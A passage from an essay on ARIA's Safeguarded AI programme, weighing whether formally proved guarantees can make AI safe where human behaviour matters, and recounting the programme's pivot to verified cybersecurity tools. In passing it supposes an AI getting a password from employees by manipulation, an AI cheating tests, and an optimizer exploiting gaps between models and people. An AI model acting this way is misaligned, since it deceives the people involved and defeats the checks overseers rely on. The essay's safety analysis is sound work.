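| Making only DNA sequences on an approved list | The list and the machine's design | The experts approve a dangerous sequence |
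| Translating a program into a safer language | The meaning of both programs and limits on what attackers can do | Someone uses the new program for a purpose it wasn't written for |
| Balancing an electrical grid | Physics and total demand | Customers all react to the same signal |
| Doing chores in a home | The robot's speed, force and reach | Children, visitors and pets do unexpected things around it |
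| Answering questions in conversation | Very little | What matters is how people respond to the answer |

In the first three rows, the designers can state and prove a useful property that doesn't mention human behavior, but that property is narrower than safety. A login system can meet its specification while a thief uses a stolen password, and an AI that can talk to employees may find it easier to get the password from them than to break the code.

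Critics have asked whether tasks like those in the last two rows are out of scope. One commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post asked how the plan would handle household robots, or a highly efficient factory that makes robots. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates point to well-understood, closed settings to argue that the approach is feasible, but to the need for guarantees on powerful AI to argue that it is important. Ammann replies that many narrow applications could together accomplish a lot, and that securing power, water and computer networks would leave a hostile AI with fewer ways to do damage. That is a good reason to build these applications, but it leaves open how to make an AI safe when its job is to deal with people.

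### What ARIA has tested

Dalrymple's earlier plan called for a model of much of the world, built from many competing theories. Kolly and Segerie explain that the set of models would have to be large enough for reality to lie close to it. They warn that sets help with known gaps in knowledge but not with possibilities nobody has thought of. They also cite Kosoy's estimate that only three people fully understood infra-Bayesianism, the theory the plan relied on. If so, few experts on human behavior could check a model written in its terms.

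They suggested starting small, with a version of the video game *Super Mario* that used sets of probabilities, and then a model of an electrical grid. About two years later, one of them wrote that nobody seemed to have published such a game, and that the lack of prototypes was the main obstacle to recommending this kind of research to policymakers. By then, Dalrymple had added a note to the original draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, saying that the ARIA thesis had largely superseded it. Liell-Cock and Staton's programming library can now compute with sets of probabilities, but they tested it on urns of colored balls.

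ARIA had planned to fund a team to develop the AI that would propose plans along with evidence of their safety, but it canceled this part of the programme in November 2025, before choosing a team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that leading AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work, almost a third of the programme's original budget, to tools for mathematical modeling and proof. In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann wrote that the programme was also changing direction because countries had become less likely to agree in time on using gatekeepers, and that it would concentrate on making society more resilient.

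ARIA dropped its original plan, though not because sets of models had failed a test. But its new starting point, cybersecurity, largely avoids the problem of human behavior. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between critical systems such as power grids and air traffic control. Dalrymple noted that an AI would find it much harder to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This is an advantage for software, since the proof can be about the exact code that will run. A proof about people covers every case in a model of them, but an optimizer can still exploit differences between the model and the people.

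Imprecise probability remains a goal in Ammann's thesis, which lists robots in human environments, healthcare triage, epidemics and the economy as possible later applications. Ammann suggests that verification of scientific models, such as those of epidemics and the economy, may have to check consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model of an epidemic can still be wrong about how many people will stay at home.

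The thesis is a plan for work up to the end of 2027, and in it Ammann reports no demonstration that includes human behavior. Some of the money for applications was still unallocated in May 2026, and ARIA was considering another call for proposals in 2027. Researchers could run a direct test without modeling the whole world. They could build a set of models from records of people doing one task, let an optimizer search for plans that pass the worst-case check, and try those plans on new people in a setting where failures do little harm. By repeating this with longer searches, they could see whether the real failure rate stays below the bound as the optimizer gets more chances to find what the set left out.
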